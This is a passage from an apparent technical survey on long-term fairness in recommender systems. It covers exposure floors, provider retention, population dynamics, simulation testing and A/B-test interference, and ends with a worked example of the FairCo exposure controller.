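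Alternatively, the platform can scale the floor to relevance, so that each creator's audience is at least a fixed fraction of the creator's relevance summed over all users. These sums are 182, 59 and 1 for creators 1, 2 and 3. A fraction of 0.36 gives creator 2 the same 21 users but guarantees creator 3 less than one user. With this floor, the loss falls to 3 percent.

| Ranking rule | Users shown creators 1, 2 and 3 | Chance that creator 2 stays | Users' total utility |
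|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's favorite | 200, 10, 0 | 0.5% | 189 |
| Floor of 10% for all | 168, 21, 21 | 50% | 165 (−13%) |
| Floor of 13% for all | 155, 27, 27 | 95% | 156 (−18%) |
| Relevance-scaled floor, creator 2 at 10% | 189, 21, 0.4 | 50% | 183 (−3%) |
| Relevance-scaled floor, creator 2 at 13% | 182, 27, 0.5 | 95% | 180 (−5%) |
| Merit-proportional exposure | 158, 51, 1 | Almost 100% | 168 (−11%) |
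| Exposure parity | 70, 70, 70 | Almost 100% | 96 (−49%) |

A floor set exactly at the threshold gives creator 2 only an even chance of staying in a given round. If that chance is the same every round, creator 2 has only a 3 percent chance of lasting five rounds. The 13 percent floors are therefore a better guide to what it takes to keep a creator.

Even the floor that sacrifices less utility lowers the total in the long run. Once creator 2 has left, the platform can show everyone creator 1, for a total utility of 182. Reliably keeping creator 2 yields 180, because group 3 is small and many users in group 2 have to watch something they like less. In this example, the floor therefore has to be justified by what the platform owes the ten users in group 3, or by benefits that the relevance scores leave out.

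De Pasquale and colleagues point out that creator 3 might be the only source of some viewpoint, in which case a floor for everyone could help prevent polarization. A relevance-scaled floor also inherits any error in the platform's scores, as merit-proportional exposure does.

### Choosing which providers to keep

Guaranteeing every provider a minimum amount of exposure is meant to keep all of them from leaving. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, instead look for the set of providers that would serve users best in the long run, given that each provider needs a minimum audience to stay.

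Their main example has six users and three providers, and each provider needs two users per round to stay. A user's reward is 2 minus their distance from the provider on a line. If the system matches each user to the closest provider, the first provider gets three users, the second gets two and the third gets one. The third provider then leaves, and its only user gets a reward of zero from the next-best match.

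Of two other users, one likes the first and second providers almost equally, and the other likes the second and third almost equally. The platform can move the latter from the second provider to the third, then fill the gap at the second by moving the former from the first. If each move lowers that user's reward by 0.1, total reward is 9.9 in every round. If the platform instead gives every user their closest match, total reward is 10.1 in the first round and 8.1 in each later round, so the subsidy produces more reward overall by the second round.

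The method represents each provider by a variable that is 1 if the platform keeps that provider and 0 if it doesn't. It then maximizes users' total utility while requiring that every provider it keeps gets enough engagement. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard, so Mladenov and colleagues solve a version that lets the variables be fractions, then round the result. For the three creators above, with a strict 10 percent threshold, the optimum would keep creator 2 and drop creator 3, for a total utility of 183.5 instead of 182. If creator 2 needed more than about 11.4 percent of the audience, the optimum would drop both creators. The result differs from the six-user example because diverted users lose 0.5 each here, compared with only 0.1 there.

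In a simulation where some topics were much more popular than others, the method kept 42 providers on average, compared with 34 under closest matches, and users were better off on average. When audiences were spread evenly, the averages were 48 and 44 providers. In simulations based on film ratings and Twitter follower data, more providers also survived and average utility was higher. But some of the users who had been best served were worse off. In another example, the policy with the highest total welfare raises the total very little and imposes a larger loss on one user.

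The objective includes only users' utility, so any fairness to providers is a by-product. A provider whose audience can easily find a substitute gets no protection. The model also assumes that the platform knows users' tastes and the audience each provider needs, and that nobody new arrives.

### When both sides grow or shrink

Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, let both populations change. More exposure attracts providers, more satisfaction attracts viewers, and a larger pool of providers improves what the platform can offer. If $\lambda$ is the size of a group and $\bar\lambda$ is the size that its current satisfaction or exposure would support, then

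$$\lambda' = (1-\eta)\lambda + \eta\bar\lambda,$$

where $\eta$ sets how quickly people respond.

Suppose 100 viewers can watch providers from group A, who are always worth 1 per view, or from group B, who are worth 0.6 plus 0.01 for each provider in the group. Group B starts with 10 providers, and its size moves toward the number of viewers it receives. A greedy ranking, which always picks the best option now, sends everyone to group A because 1 is more than 0.7. Group B's providers eventually all leave, and viewers keep getting 1 per view. If the platform divides viewers equally, group B grows to 50 providers worth 1.1 per view, and viewers average 1.05. If it sends everyone to group B, viewers are worse off at first but eventually get 1.6 per view.

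Greedy ranking fails here because growth benefits the two groups differently. Kiyohara and colleagues prove that if all the relationships are linear and every provider group benefits equally from growth, greedy ranking produces higher welfare than any mixture that spreads exposure by adding random ranking. When the effects differ or level off, greedy ranking can produce lower welfare than random ranking.

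A policy's shortfall consists of policy regret, the loss from not choosing the best ranking for the people now present, and population regret, the loss from having the wrong people present. Greedy ranking eliminates policy regret but does not account for population regret. A look-ahead method chooses the ranking that would give the highest welfare at the population sizes that ranking leads toward. A platform can also mix the look-ahead and greedy rankings.

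In a simulation with 20 groups of viewers and 20 of providers, the look-ahead method produced more welfare than either greedy or random ranking. Random ranking kept the most providers but used exposure less efficiently. The order changed with preferences taken from KuaiRec, a dataset of 1,411 viewers and 3,326 short videos. Greedy ranking beat random ranking, look-ahead did about as well as greedy, and a mixture with 60 percent look-ahead did best. Both tests simulated population changes, so neither shows how real creators respond, but the KuaiRec result is a reason not to assume that growth will make up for any welfare lost by spreading exposure more widely.

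### Exposure that matches what people need

Dividing attention equally among users may not keep the most people on a platform. Suppose one user of a dating site is content with one match a month and another needs three. Giving each of them two would leave the second dissatisfied, while giving one match to the first and three to the second would satisfy both.

Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* that on dating and recruiting platforms, fair exposure improves retention only if it happens to match what popular and less popular users need to stay. On a large Japanese dating platform, they found that users with few matches were much more likely to be gone the next month, and that the first few matches made the most difference.

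Their method, MRet, estimates a retention curve for each user, $f_x(m)$, which gives the chance that user $x$ stays after $m$ matches. If $r$ is the chance that $x$ and $y$ match, the value of showing $y$ to $x$ in a single top place is

$$\big[f_x(m_x + r) - f_x(m_x)\big] + \big[f_y(m_y + r) - f_y(m_y)\big].$$

The ranking therefore counts the gain in retention for both people. Finding the best full list is computationally hard. But if each extra match adds less than the one before, the platform can approximate that list by scoring each candidate separately and sorting by score.

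In a simulation with 2,000 users, MRet retained more people than ranking by match probability, though it produced about 70 percent as many matches. It also retained more people than FairCo, the merit-proportional controller by Morik and colleagues. FairCo and a version of MRet that knew the true retention curves produced similar distributions of matches, but FairCo often gave users more or fewer matches than they needed.

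With preferences from the dating platform, matches were rare, and both FairCo and random ranking retained fewer users than maximizing matches did. MRet again retained the most users. This test was also a simulation, built from data on 1,000 men and 1,000 women who had relatively many interactions. The retention curves came from comparing users with different numbers of matches, which may exaggerate the effect of a match, because people who log in often have more chances to match and are also more likely to log in the following month.

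MRet gives no priority to someone whose retention curve is flat. This includes people who will leave whatever happens and people who stay because they have no alternative, such as a seller who depends on one marketplace. A platform that uses retention as its long-run target could therefore retain people who have no alternative while treating them badly.

*Fairness as an Investment* (2026) finds that equal treatment has a similar limit outside ranking. It uses Norwegian consumer and market data to model virtual power plants, which coordinate many electricity customers. Customers were more likely to remain available if the operator had used their services before. Moderate fairness in choosing which customers to use could raise long-run profit, but too much equalization eventually lowered it.

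### When a metric improves because people have left

In the first example, the platform initially serves 45 percent of its users. After 29 rounds it serves 49.5 percent, although neither group's chance of a recommendation has changed. The average rises because the group with the lower rate has nearly disappeared. This is survivorship bias, the error of measuring only those who remain. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) notes the same effect in the model by Hashimoto and colleagues, where overall accuracy can improve as a badly served minority shrinks.

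*Lost in the Funnel* (2026), a paper on candidates who pass through successive stages of a ranking system, gives an identity that separates the causes. If $p_g$ and $r_g$ are a group's share and average result before selection, and $p_g'$ and $r_g'$ are the same quantities among those who remain, then

$$\sum_g p_g' r_g' = \sum_g p_g r_g + \sum_g (p_g' - p_g)\,r_g + \sum_g p_g'(r_g' - r_g).$$

The terms on the right are the original average, the effect of the changed mix of groups, and the change within groups. For the users above, they are 45.05, 4.5 and 0 percentage points, so the whole improvement comes from the changed mix. The last term can be misleading too, because a group's average also rises when its less popular members leave, as in the earlier example with followers.

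In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate bank loans rather than rankings to show how departures can distort a fairness measure. Applicants who could not repay leave once refused, while those who could repay leave after two refusals in a row. Each applicant also sees the outcomes of ten others, eight of them from the same group, and any refused applicant leaves if their own group seems to be refused more often than the other.

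With no fairness rule, measured unfairness was lower when people could leave than when nobody could. This was because more members of the disadvantaged group had left and were no longer counted, not because the bank had treated the group better. The table shows the results after five steps, where 0 means no long-term unfairness.

| Rule | Applicants remaining | Gap in retention between groups | Long-term unfairness |
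|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 14.0 points | 0.244 |
| Equal approval rates | 18.0% | 2.8 points | 0.610 |
| Equal approval rates among those able to repay | 22.4% | 3.6 points | 0.329 |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 24.2% | 1.6 points | 0.053 |

The last rule requires that an applicant's chance of approval at a future date would be the same if they belonged to the other group. It kept the most people and had the least unfairness, and its unfairness score was almost the same whether or not people could leave. Requiring equal approval rates narrowed the retention gap but reversed which group left faster, and it led to the most long-term unfairness. The data were synthetic and the rules for leaving were assumed, so the ranking of the four policies may not hold elsewhere.

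The retention gap between groups can narrow even as the disadvantaged group disappears. Without a fairness rule, the gap fell from 26.6 percentage points at the second step to 14.0 at the fifth. If the groups started out equal in size, as they did on average, then 57 percent of the disadvantaged group and 84 percent of the other remained at the second step, and 8 and 22 percent at the fifth. Members of the disadvantaged group were therefore about two thirds as likely as others to remain at the second step, but only a little more than one third as likely at the fifth.

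## Testing a fairness rule before and after launch

The simulation by Dankloff and colleagues tracked everyone who started, including those who left. An audit of today's ranking lacks this record and can't show the ranking's later effects. To look further ahead, a platform can simulate the rule before launch or test it on real users and providers. A simulation can cover years in minutes, but its results depend on assumptions about how people behave. A live test needs fewer assumptions but takes longer, and the usual design gives wrong results when providers compete or users are linked.

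### Three early simulations

*Fairness Is Not Static* is a 2020 simulation study by D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google. Srinivasan (2020) describes the software they built for it in *ML-fairness-gym*. The software simulates an agent, such as a bank, that sees a group of applicants and makes a decision. The decision changes the applicants, and the agent then decides again.

The lending case extends the one-step model by Liu and colleagues to many steps. One bank maximizes profit, and the other does the same but must lend to an equal share of creditworthy applicants in each group, a rule called equal opportunity. The second bank sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, so more of the group's borrowers defaulted, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under the first bank. But the group also received many more loans. Srinivasan points out that the rule looks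 harmful if we measure welfare by credit scores and helpful if we measure it by loans. Equal opportunity at every step also failed to produce equal opportunity over the whole simulation, for the same reason as in the earlier example of the job site with busy and slow months.

In the admissions case described in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), colleges choose among students who can raise their scores at different costs, for example by taking preparation courses. One measure of harm is social burden, the average cost to a group's members of being admitted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) showed that when an institution makes its decisions more accurate, the gap in burden between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group can widen. Someone who tested only accuracy would count that change as an improvement.

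The attention-allocation case is closest to ranking. An agent with limited attention decides which sites to monitor for incidents. If it records incidents only where it looks, its data depend on its own past decisions, just as clicks depend on past rankings. D'Amour and colleagues concluded from the three cases that analyzing a single step does not fully show the long-term consequences.

According to Gohar and colleagues, researchers in this area often build a model of one domain, show that a biased policy causes harm in that model, and then propose a fairer policy. The same people therefore choose both the assumptions and the remedy, so readers need to know which assumptions produced the result.

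### Building a simulation

**Starting data.** Most simulations start from real data and then assume how people change. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), for example, bases its initial populations on data such as credit scores and assumes simple dynamics. The starting state can decide the result if the system has several steady states, or if one group starts with more links. Real logs also contain the effects of earlier rankings. If a simulation treats logged clicks as people's true preferences, it treats any bias in those clicks as true too, and the simulated platform can never discover the error. A better design gives each item a true relevance that the simulated platform can't see. Because the true values are known in a simulation, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* can include a comparison method that has access to the true disparity. The comparison shows how much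 fairness a platform loses by not seeing the outcomes of people it rejected.

How effective a fairness rule looks in a simulation can depend heavily on how the simulation models user choice. Suppose a rule puts ten items by small providers in the last ten places of a list of 30. If users pick every item with equal probability, these items get 33 percent of the choices. If users choose in proportion to the usual position weights, they get 23 percent, less than the top three items get together. The choice model should also allow for users who prefer their own group or trust whatever comes first.

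In a simulation that never retrains its ranker, clicks can't change later scores, so one of the main feedback loops is missing. The length of the training window also matters. If a platform retrains every four weeks, the lists shown since the last retraining make up about 4 percent of the training data with a two-year window, and all of it with a four-week window.

Each rule's run should start with the same people, items and links, as in the network simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, so that differences in the results come from the rules. Tuning one method more carefully than the others can also make a comparison unfair. For each method, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* reports the setting with the highest reward among those that keep the disparity below 0.05. Switching the rule off partway through some runs is also useful because it shows whether the rule has changed the system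 or only its output.

A gap that grows by 2 percent per round is 22 percent larger after ten rounds and about seven times as large after 100, so the simulation should run until the results stop changing, or for as long as the platform expects to use the rule. It also helps to report results throughout the simulation, since some methods do worse at first and better later, as LTP-MMF did on the Steam dataset.

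**Repeated runs.** Because chance can determine which group leads, a single run proves little. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, repeat each simulation until the margin of error is less than 5 percent of the average result. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\bar x$ the average, the number of runs has to exceed

$$m = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2\left(\frac{s}{\bar x}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}537\left(\frac{s}{\bar x}\right)^2 .$$

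The test requires 16 runs if the standard deviation is a tenth of the average, and 385 if it is half the average. The formula fails when the average is close to zero, as it may be for a rule that leaves fairness unchanged. A fixed margin, such as one percentage point, works better in that case.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

The last step is to change the assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds. This step is risky to skip because, in the qualification model by Zhang and colleagues, the same fairness rule can promote equality or increase disparity, depending on what drives changes in people's qualifications.

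FairSense automates this search. The developer lists the choices the platform can make, such as the model or the decision threshold, and uncertain facts about the world, such as how far a default lowers a credit score, with several possible values for each. FairSense simulates the combinations and fits a regression to estimate how much of the variation in long-term unfairness comes from each factor and each pair of factors. Yining She and colleagues tested it in three domains, none of which was ranking.

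| Case | Combinations | Most influential setting | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | 768 | Whether the bank maximizes profit or applies equal opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Type of prediction model | 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | Share of incidents discovered outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

In each case, one setting mattered far more than the rest, so a developer could concentrate on measuring or choosing it. The policing result also fits the earlier evidence on exploration, since unfairness fell when the system learned more about places where it had not sent extra police.

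Testers don't need to try every combination of settings. For ten settings with two values each, 12 well-chosen combinations of the 1,024 can cover every pair of values for any two settings. In the lending case, She et al. obtained almost the same ranking of settings from 135 combinations as from 768, in 24 minutes instead of more than two hours.

The percentages depend on the ranges that the developer enters. A setting that varies only slightly in the simulation will seem unimportant even if it varies widely in reality. For a network, sensible settings to vary are homophily, how often members of each group look at recommendations, and how quickly links lapse, because these determined the results in earlier sections.

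Simulated behavior should also include attempts to exploit the rule. Patro and colleagues warn that fairness rules can reward sellers for duplicating their listings. If a rule guarantees every listing 100 views, a seller who posts the same product three times gets 300. A simulation with a fixed catalogue wouldn't reveal this. *Simulating Eutopia* criticizes most research on long-term fairness for a similar assumption, that people don't change their behavior in response to predictions.

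Yining She and colleagues didn't check their FairSense simulations against real outcomes. They compared two of the cases with earlier theoretical models and found agreement, but the loan simulation uses the same credit data as the model it agrees with and makes similar assumptions. FairSense is therefore useful for deciding what to measure, but its numbers aren't forecasts.

### Fifty rounds with two re-ranking methods

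In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) report one of the more hopeful results for recommendation. They simulated about 50 rounds with eight algorithms, ranging from simple methods based on similar users to neural networks, and a baseline that recommends the most popular items.

In every round, each user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and rated it close to 4 out of 5. The system added these ratings to its data and retrained. The researchers ran each simulation five times and averaged the results. By the formula above, five runs are enough for a 5 percent margin only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 6 percent of the average.

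The researchers tested two re-ranking methods. xQuAD promotes less popular items, meaning those outside the smallest set of items that accounts for 80 percent of interactions. Calibration matches the mix of popular and unpopular items in a user's list to the mix in that user's history. A weight between 0 and 1 controls how strongly each method changes the original list, and the researchers tried 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

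| Dataset | Users | Items | Starting ratings per user | Simulated share of ratings after 50 rounds | Effect of re-ranking on popularity bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 5,949 | 2,810 | 96 | 34% | Lasting, at weights of 0.6 and 0.8 |
| MovieLens-100k | 887 | 822 | 59 | 46% | Similar to MovieLens-1M |
| Epinions | 8,485 | 8,462 | 35 | 59% | Often limited |
| Amazon Music | 10,631 | 8,594 | 10 | 84% | Similar to Epinions |

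The researchers measured fairness as the difference in how often the system recommended popular and unpopular items that users had chosen. On MovieLens-1M, re-ranking kept popularity bias lower throughout the simulation. Results were less consistent on Epinions, where each user has rated a much smaller share of the items. With BPRMF, an algorithm that strongly favored popular items, fairness sometimes declined over time, and re-ranking had little effect even at high weights. Combining Mult-VAE, a neural network, with xQuAD gave the fairest results on both datasets.

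The choice of algorithm also mattered. Several of the most accurate methods recommended a shrinking part of the catalogue, while the neural networks covered more of it. Another accurate method, iALS, avoided the most popular items but almost never recommended the least popular ones. It therefore scored well on average popularity but poorly on coverage of unpopular items, so a platform that measured only one of these could easily misjudge it.

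Average popularity can also grow faster than it would under random recommendations without any increase in relative inequality. Holzleitner and colleagues compare its growth with that of a random benchmark, which adds about two ratings per item per round on MovieLens-1M. Over 50 rounds, the total number of ratings grows by 52 percent. If every item kept its share, one that started with 2,000 ratings would gain about 1,040, compared with about 106 under random recommendations. The Gini index is better evidence of growing inequality because it depends on shares, and it showed increasing concentration for almost every algorithm.

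### Why this result is more hopeful than the others

In the network simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, fairness rules didn't stop the gap from growing. Bauer and Ferraro found that no strategy broke the feedback loop in music recommendation. The simulation by Holzleitner and colleagues differs from both studies in ways that favor re-ranking.

Every item in a user's list has the same 1 in 30 chance of being chosen, regardless of its position or popularity. In the terms of the general test, conversion rates are equal and popularity brings no extra clicks once an item is on the list. Changing exposure should work under these conditions. Users also like every item they pick, so an obscure item never falls behind because users disliked it.

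The rules also define groups differently. xQuAD and Calibration group items by popularity, so they act directly on the advantage that drives the loop. Exposure parity between women and men doesn't, because popular members of each group still get more exposure than unpopular ones. An unpopular song also leaves the disadvantaged group if it becomes popular, whereas gaining followers doesn't change a person's gender group.

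The studies also use different standards of success. Holzleitner and colleagues applied re-ranking in every round and call its effect sustained if results stay better than they would have been without it. By that standard, the steady improvement in women's exposure that Bauer and Ferraro found would also count as sustained, so the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. Neither study shows that the benefit would last after the platform stopped re-ranking.

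Relying on the accuracy figures from late rounds also seems risky. The researchers split the growing dataset at random into training and test data, so by round 50 most of the Epinions test data consisted of simulated choices from earlier recommendations. A system can score well by predicting choices that its own recommendations influenced.

### Cumulative bias and current bias

A useful measure has to detect a change soon after it happens. Suppose 80 percent of a network's first 10,000 interactions are within groups, and a new recommender then lowers the share to 50 percent. The cumulative share is still 77 percent after 1,000 new interactions and 65 percent after 10,000. Someone who looked only at the cumulative share would underestimate the recommender's effect.

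A measure that counts only changes from the start can lead to the opposite mistake. FairSense can score a system by the largest increase in unfairness over its initial level. A bank whose approval gap stays at 30 percentage points scores zero, while one whose gap rises from 5 to 15 points scores 10, even though the second bank is fairer at every moment. This affects how to interpret the lending result, because She and colleagues used this measure to judge the profit-maximizing bank fairer in the long run. Reports should give the level as well as the change, state whether they compare groups by gap or ratio, and count everyone who was present at the start, including those who left.

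Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, separate cumulative from current bias with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. For one type of interaction, such as contacts within a group, a simple version is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_k < t} \alpha\, e^{-\beta (t - t_k)} .$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the current rate of interactions and $\mu$ is the rate there would be without any influence from the past. Each earlier interaction, at time $t_k$, adds $\alpha$ to the rate, and this addition fades at speed $\beta$. If $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_c$ are the current rates within and across groups, then current bias is

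$$B = \frac{\lambda_w}{\lambda_w + \lambda_c} .$$

The model also distinguishes preference from reinforcement. An interaction leads directly to $\alpha/\beta$ further ones on average, so the long-run rate satisfies $\lambda^* = \mu + (\alpha/\beta)\lambda^*$, which gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mu}{1 - \alpha/\beta} .$$

Suppose people have no preference, so $\mu = 1$ both within and across groups, and $\beta = 1$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 within groups and 0.2 across them, the long-run rates are 2.5 and 1.25. Reinforcement alone then causes two thirds of interactions to be within groups.

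In the same model, the distance from the long-run rate shrinks in proportion to $e^{-(\beta-\alpha)t}$, so the system settles more slowly when reinforcement is stronger. This is why a fairer recommender may need to be observed for longer.

| $\alpha$, with $\mu = \beta = 1$ | Long-run rate | Time to cover half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.9 |
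| 0.95 | 20 | 13.9 |

If $\alpha$ reaches $\beta$, the rate never settles. Perez and colleagues point out that ordinary recommenders strengthen reinforcement within groups, while fairness-oriented ones strengthen it across groups. Both can bring the system closer to this limit, so early results from either may be of little use for predicting its long-term behavior.

They tested six link prediction models, which estimate who is likely to connect with whom, on artificial networks with three groups. Four of the models are designed for fairness, and the other two, GCN and Node2Vec, are not. In one version of the test the model stayed fixed, and in the other it was retrained halfway through. The table shows current bias, averaged over ten runs.

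| Model | Fairness aim | Bias without retraining | Bias with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Node2Vec | No | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| CrossWalk | Yes | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| UGE | Yes | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| DeBayes | Yes | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| FairDrop | Yes | 0.63 | 0.61 |

CrossWalk seems slightly better than GCN without retraining but has no advantage with it, so testing only a fixed model would have been misleading. Node2Vec did almost as well as the best fairness methods, even though it wasn't designed for fairness. FairDrop had the lowest bias after retraining, but it also increased reinforcement across groups. Perez and colleagues recommend monitoring it for longer in case interactions across groups keep growing.

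Their estimates depend on strong simplifications. They fix $\beta$ at 1 and assume that interactions between one pair of groups don't affect any other pair. They also estimate $\mu$ from the average rate before the recommender starts, which counts any reinforcement already present as preference. Most live platforms have no period without recommendations to use as a baseline. A platform can still get much of the benefit by calculating the within-group share separately for each month, but this measures only segregation, not differences in network size.

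### When an ordinary A/B test gives the wrong answer

In an ordinary A/B test, a platform applies a new ranking to a random half of its users and compares them with the other half. This works if what happens to one half doesn't affect the other. Statisticians call such an effect interference, and it is almost unavoidable in rankings.

Suppose 100 small sellers compete for 1,000 orders a day, so each gets ten on average. To test a boost, the platform applies it to a random 50 of them, who now get 12 orders each, while the others get eight. The boosted sellers get 50 percent more orders than the others. But if the platform boosts all 100, each will get ten again, because the extra orders in the test came from the sellers who weren't boosted.

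Links between members can cause the opposite error. Suppose half of the members receive a new recommendation list, which leads each of them to make two extra connections. If the people they connect with are spread evenly over all members, each member also gains one connection by being recommended. Members with the new list then gain three connections and the others gain one, a difference of two. If everyone had the new list, each member would gain four, so the test measures only half the effect.

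Shared training data can completely hide the effect of a new ranking. Suppose 100 users see item X first and another 100 see the equally good item Y first. In the first group, X gets 50 clicks and Y gets about 32, and in the second group the numbers are reversed. If the platform trains one model on all the clicks, each item has about 82, and X loses its advantage in both groups. The comparison will then show no difference in the next round, even though the new ranking worked. To avoid this, the platform needs a separate model for each group, trained only on that group's data.

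Randomly assigning users to rankings with or without the fairness rule can measure some effects, such as how much the rule reduces clicks in the short run. But it can't show whether the rule keeps providers on the platform, because each provider gets exposure from both groups of users.

### Randomizing providers and whole markets

To measure effects on providers, a platform can assign the providers themselves to the old or new rule. Simply boosting half of them isn't enough because, as the example of the 100 sellers shows, the boosted providers can gain just because the others were left out. One solution is to calculate two complete rankings, one with the rule applied to everyone and one with it applied to nobody, and then show each provider as close as possible to their place in the ranking they were assigned to. This method is only approximate because two providers will sometimes be due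 the same place.

For long-run effects, it is usually better to randomize whole markets, such as cities, product categories or separate parts of a network, so that providers who compete with each other and users who are likely to connect are mostly under the same rule. However, this makes the test less precise. With 20 cities, ten under each rule, an effect must be at least about 1.25 times the standard deviation between cities for the test to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 200 separate markets, this falls to 0.4 times. Comparing each market's results with its own past results can improve precision further.

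Some platforms could also alternate weekly between two rules in the same market. This works for effects that disappear quickly, but it is unsuitable for measuring a feedback loop because followers gained under one rule remain the next week, when the other rule is in use.

A long holdout keeps the old ranking in some markets for months after the rest have switched. The right length depends on how quickly the system settles. If 10 percent of followers lapse each month and existing followers don't attract new ones, a two-month test captures 19 percent of the long-run effect and a year captures 72 percent. A gain of four followers after two months would then imply a gain of about 21 in the long run. If only 5 percent lapse each month, the same result would imply about 41. Extrapolating from a short test is therefore risky without measuring how quickly followers lapse.

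### Real evidence of a feedback loop

The Music Lab is the best-known experiment to use separate markets. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 participants download songs they hadn't heard before. Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers divided the others among eight separate copies of the market, which all started with no downloads. These participants also saw how often earlier participants in their copy had downloaded each song. In a second version, songs appeared in order of popularity, which strengthened the influence of earlier choices.

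Stronger influence made success more unequal and less predictable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere. Since the copies had the same songs and similar participants, the differences between them came from chance early choices and the feedback that followed. A real platform is like a single copy, so its history can't show which providers would have succeeded if the first few clicks had been different.

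A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the displayed popularity of the songs for some of its 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the best songs tended to recover. This is strong evidence that displaying a wrong score can make it partly true, and that high quality offers some protection. Neither experiment tested a fairness rule or compared groups of providers.

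Evidence on fairness rules themselves is much weaker. Patro and colleagues wrote in 2022 that continually rebalancing exposure had not yet been shown in practice to overcome an early advantage, and that early evidence suggested it might not. The live test by Nandy and colleagues left open whether members who receive more invitations become more active viewers. Keeping the old ranking in some parts of the network for a year could have answered that question.

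## Choosing a long-run target and adjusting the ranking toward it

A platform that runs a year-long test has to decide in advance which gap it hopes to close. The gap could be in exposure, income, links, qualifications or retention, and a ranking that equalizes one of these will usually leave some of the others unequal.

A platform controls exposure directly and can count it the same day. Income matters more to most providers, but it also depends on their prices and on what buyers like. On a social network, links determine whom a member meets later, but to equalize them the platform has to influence whom its members connect with. Qualifications are the most durable target, because a platform may be able to stop intervening once two groups are equally qualified, but they change slowly and are hard to measure. Retention is easy to measure and has commercial value, but it is a poor guide to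 how a platform treats people who have nowhere else to go.

### Treatment or outcomes

Many people would object to every target except exposure, because a job site doesn't control whom employers hire. It also seems wrong to move one candidate down the list because employers keep rejecting another. LinkedIn's policy of leaving outcomes to product design reflects this view. Targeting outcomes can also make treatment less equal. Morik and colleagues ranked films by five studios and found that making clicks proportional to relevance could increase unfairness in exposure.

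The main reply is that treatment and outcomes are hard to separate once rankings repeat. A seller's reviews and an applicant's work history partly result from earlier rankings, and the platform uses them to produce the next one. Even if it treats people with equal scores equally, it may be passing on the effects of its earlier rankings. A reasonable compromise is to hold the platform responsible only for the part of a gap in income or hiring that its ranking causes, which experiments with separate markets can estimate. If group B earns 30 percent less than group A under a random ranking and 45 percent less under the usual one, the usual ranking accounts for 15 percentage points of the gap.

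A standard of treatment can also apply over a long period. *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints* (Brantley, Fang and colleagues, 2023) cites a settlement between Meta and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development that requires Meta to show each housing ad equally to protected groups over the ad's lifetime. An imbalance on one day is acceptable if later days make up for it.

### Equal exposure, unequal income

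Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, define an item's income in one ranking as its exposure multiplied by what a unit of exposure is worth at that moment. Over $n$ rankings, item $i$ earns

$$I_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n} e_{i,t}\,\mu_{i,t},$$

where $e_{i,t}$ is its exposure and $\mu_{i,t}$ its income per unit of exposure at time $t$. Rankings are income-fair if total income is proportional to relevance.

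Suppose two equally relevant restaurants share a list. X comes first at lunchtime and second in mid-afternoon, and Y does the opposite, so each gets an exposure of 1.63 a day. If a view at lunchtime is worth three times as much as one in the afternoon, X's exposure is worth 3.63 and Y's 2.89, so X gets about 26 percent more value. The platform can fix this by swapping their places every other day.

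Swapping isn't enough if X earns twice as much per view at all hours. Even if Y always came first, X would still earn 26 percent more than Y, because second place gets 63 percent as much exposure as first. The platform would also have to ask why X earns more. Compensating Y for bad luck with time slots is easier to defend than compensating Y for charging too much.

### A proportional controller, step by step

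Once a platform has chosen a target, it needs a way to correct the ranking when it drifts. The simplest is a proportional controller, which applies a correction in proportion to the current error. FairCo, the controller by Morik and colleagues, uses one to keep exposure proportional to relevance. Before each ranking it does the following:

1. Add up each group's average exposure per member so far, and divide by the group's average estimated relevance.
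2. Find the group with the highest result. Every other group's shortfall is its distance from that result.
3. Multiply each group's shortfall by a constant, $\lambda$, and add this boost to the relevance score of each of its members.
4. Sort everyone by the adjusted score.

For candidate $i$ in group $g$, the adjusted score is

$$\hat u_i + \lambda\left(\max_h \frac{E_h}{M_h} - \frac{E_g}{M_g}\right),$$

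where $E_g$ is the group's accumulated exposure per member and $M_g$ its average relevance. The correction requires no randomization and takes little more computation than an ordinary sort.

The table shows the method applied to the six job applicants from the first section, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75.

| Round | Boost for group B | Order | Exposure per member (A, B) | Group B's total shortfall | Shortfall per round |
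|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 | 0.710, 0.391 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| 2 | 0.038 | B1 A1 B2 A2 B3 A3 | 0.473, 0.629 | 0.155 | 0.078 |
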